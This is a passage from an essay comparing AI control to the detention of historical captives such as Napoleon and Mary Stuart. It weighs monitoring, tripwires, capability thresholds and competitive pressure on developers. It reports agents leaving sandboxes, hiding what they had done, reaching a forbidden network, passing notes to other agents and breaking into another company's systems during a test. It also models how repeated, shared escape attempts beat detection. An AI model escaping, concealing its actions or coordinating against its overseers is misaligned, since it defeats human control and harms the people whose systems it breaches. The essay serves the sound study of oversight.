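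OpenAI lists its safeguards as monitoring, alignment and security. As in detention, these safeguards can fail together. If alignment fails, the model may have a reason to attack monitoring and security, and a model that is good at hacking may succeed. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to keep up, but the defending models could have the same blind spots as the models they guard against.

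OpenAI's safety case for one training run, meaning its written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September 2026 an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair. An argument like this provides two layers of protection only if somebody has tested each assumption separately.

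The percentages in the calculation are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the problems that need research.

A captive prince makes few escape attempts, because each one takes weeks or months to prepare, needs accomplices and is hard to hide if it fails. After the boatman brought Mary back to Lochleven, her keepers banned George Douglas from the island. A developer may run thousands of instances of a model in a day, and a failed attempt by one of them can look like an ordinary program error. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, some by leaving their sandboxes or hiding what they had done. By October OpenAI had told more than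 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. We can't calculate a failure rate from either figure, because nobody has published how many opportunities agents had to misbehave.

Real attempts are not independent either. The 67 per cent in the table assumes that the common fault comes and goes, like fog over the signal stations. If the fault is instead a permanent hole that any attempt would find, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it exists, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is only about 11 per cent. But a permanent hole may also be hard to find. If one exists and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, 50 attempts will probably miss it, but 5,000 will almost certainly find it. Agents that share what they learn will find it sooner.

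Keepers can learn from failed attempts too, and they lose one of their best protections if they ignore those attempts because nothing came of them. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that the keepers notice a failed one and put an end to the attempts. A captive who keeps trying then has a chance of *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*) of eventually escaping. If *s* is 2.2 per cent and the keepers notice half of all failures, his chance of escape is about 4 per cent, however many times he tries. If they notice only one failure in twenty, it rises to 31 per cent.

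### Which early acts should count

Noticing warning signs is useful only if somebody knows how to respond. On Elba, Campbell noticed the extra soldiers, the secret recruiters and the salt meat, but he thought that Napoleon committed no clear offence until the troops began to embark, and by then the gates were shut. The Allies could have decided in 1814 to send a squadron to Portoferraio, with orders to stop any armed ship that left, if Napoleon's guard grew beyond 400 men or a recruiter was caught in Italy. None of the signs proved that Napoleon meant to leave, but proof is unnecessary when a tripwire triggers a mild enough response.

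An AI developer could write a similar list, which might include an agent contacting other agents without permission, trying to reach a forbidden network, or altering a record of its own actions. Under such a rule, the note that one of OpenAI's agents left for others on 12 May 2026 would have led to an inquiry two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight makes the note's importance easier to see, as it does with the saddlers and the salt meat.

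The main published frameworks instead mostly require safeguards when a model's capabilities reach a set threshold, whether or not it has tried to use them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

| | What triggers a response | Who decides | What follows |
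|---|---|---|---|
| Elba, 1815 | Nothing agreed beforehand | Campbell and Adye, on their own responsibility | Pursuit after the escape |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | High or Critical capability | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Safeguards before release or during development |
| Anthropic's thresholds | For example, a model able to replace all its researchers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report and a decision on whether to proceed |
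| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Results suggesting that a critical capability is near | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" approves deployments | A response plan, which may move the threshold |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams | A pause, unless they can rule out a real breach within 30 minutes |

Capability thresholds have a clear advantage because they can give warning before the captive acts. Campbell knew for months that Napoleon had the ships to leave on any day. Napoleon had in effect crossed a threshold, but nobody had decided what to do in response. OpenAI did better with Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. It then required monitoring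 whenever Astra used tools, and kept many of the model's jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

These thresholds are weakest when the dangerous ability is concealment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, and in the top tier monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. A model that has reached either tier may be able to hide that it has. OpenAI calls most of this scheme "exploratory". Google DeepMind sets an earlier threshold, when it cannot rule out that a model's stealth and awareness of its situation would let it seriously undermine human control. DeepMind then has the risk assessed periodically and adds safeguards if the assessors find it unacceptable.

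A threshold also offers less protection than it appears to if the company that set it can move it. Google DeepMind may adjust an alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical capability and the risk remains acceptable. This is sensible when the original threshold was a bad guess, but a company under pressure will be tempted to decide that it was. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the earlier warning levels but describes the section on governance as thin and outside accountability as limited.

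OpenAI's monitoring rule comes closest to what Elba lacked. It concerns acts, names the people who must respond, and requires them to pause the activity unless they have evidence of a false alarm. Campbell would have needed evidence of an offence to intervene. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something, and the whole process could take an hour. At the pace of the July attack, that is enough time for nearly 300 actions. Three teams also share the decision, and researchers waiting for the results of a run may see a doubtful alarm differently from the security staff. The rule would be stronger if any one team could order the pause.

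Early tripwires produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. People who answer that many will soon stop taking them seriously. If a more careful check then dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones, about eight true and ten false alarms remain, which a team can handle. OpenAI's series of investigators works on this principle. In this example, though, about two of the ten dangerous sessions get through.

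The guards of Ivan VI needed nobody's permission to act on their tripwire, but the prescribed response was to kill him, which could not have been undone after a false alarm. A developer can restart a paused job, so it can set its tripwires to go off early and let fairly junior staff act on them, provided that managers don't punish people for pausing something harmless.

### Whether the captor keeps it up

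Britain had to hold one man on St Helena for the rest of his life, at a yearly cost that was high but fairly predictable. It had nothing to gain by giving Napoleon more freedom, but an AI developer earns money from its AI's work and often earns more if it loosens the controls.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same machines. Monitoring also takes more computing power as the models are used more, whereas Lowe's garrison did not have to expand when Napoleon did more.

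Developers have already made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Google DeepMind considers the safeguards on other public models when it judges some releases, reasoning that a new model adds little danger if similar ones are already available with few protections.

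Anthropic's earlier, firmer policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability and committed the company to pause development if it could not provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version that Anthropic (2026) announced in February dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

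Anthropic's argument for continuing is worth considering. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster every year. The combined risk is about 9.6 per cent a year. If one of them stops, it falls to 7.8 per cent, and that company may go out of business. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 4.9 per cent and none of them falls behind the others. But each developer can use the same calculation to excuse carrying on as before, and if all five do, the combined risk stays at 9.6 per cent.

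Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that can do its researchers' work. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models that capable have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. The firm commitments therefore don't apply in a close race against careless rivals, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The policy does make it harder to quietly use rivals as an excuse, because the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the risks others already pose.

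Competition has not made pauses impossible. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and described "great cost and delays" to its research. Both halts were short and came only after incidents. After the September incident, OpenAI added safeguards, cut off internet access during the training of its leading models, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, according to KSL, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. No one yet knows whether a leading company would stop for a year because of a warning alone.

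Napoleon's captors reduced this problem by making him the common prisoner of four powers and putting one of them in charge. If each power had held its own Napoleon and hired him out as a general, the agreement of August 1815 would have been much harder to keep. Cotra told Sabin that developers need rules that somebody enforces "uniformly and fairly". Anthropic likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. This would give every company a reason to keep up controls that are hard for any one of them to maintain alone.

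### A superhuman captive, or a willing one

Nuclear engineers have studied layered safeguards and common-cause failures for decades, with far more data than a dozen captive rulers can supply, and AI developers should borrow from their work. The historical cases are still useful because a captive, unlike a reactor, can study her keepers and wait for a change of shift, as Mary Stuart did.

A more serious objection is that a system much more capable than any person might use a method that nobody has imagined. Napoleon was exceptional, but Lowe could understand anything he was likely to try, and a competent officer could have listed the ways off St Helena in an afternoon. The layer calculation is meaningless against an unimagined method, because all the safeguards share the weakness that people designed them. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that once AI systems do much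 of the research behind its risk assessments, analysts will have to consider that the systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

The objection is right that St Helena gives no reason to expect that people could hold such a system, but it has less force against the lessons of failed detention. An arrangement that Napoleon could have beaten is unlikely to stop a cleverer system that is also trying to escape, so Elba remains a useful warning. Machines could also help the keepers, though people would then have to trust those machines. OpenAI's failures in 2026 were partly ordinary ones, such as warnings that did not reach the right people and monitors that nobody had turned on, and these are worth fixing whatever later systems can do. Still, historical captives may be a useful guide for only a short time. The top tier of OpenAI's loss-of-control scale already describes a model that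 outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects.

The opposite objection is that a model that shares its developer's aims is not a prisoner, because it has no reason to escape. Treating it like Napoleon could lead a developer to spend its effort on containment when it should be working on the model's motives. Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the places where developers test their agents. The developer may also misjudge a system that would have kept its word, as the French seem to have misjudged Abd el-Kader.

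A developer cannot yet reliably tell a well-meaning system from one that is waiting for a chance to act against it. The agents in July had no plan to take power, but they still broke into another company's computers while trying to do well on a test. Honest cashiers accept that someone else will count the till, and a system with good aims would lose little from similar checks. The objection does change the purpose of the checks. A developer can use the time under them to find out what its system is like, and relax particular controls as the evidence improves, whereas Lowe's job was to keep Napoleon on the island until he died, and nothing Napoleon did there could have earned his release. Relaxing controls requires evidence the system could not have staged, which today's tests only partly provide.
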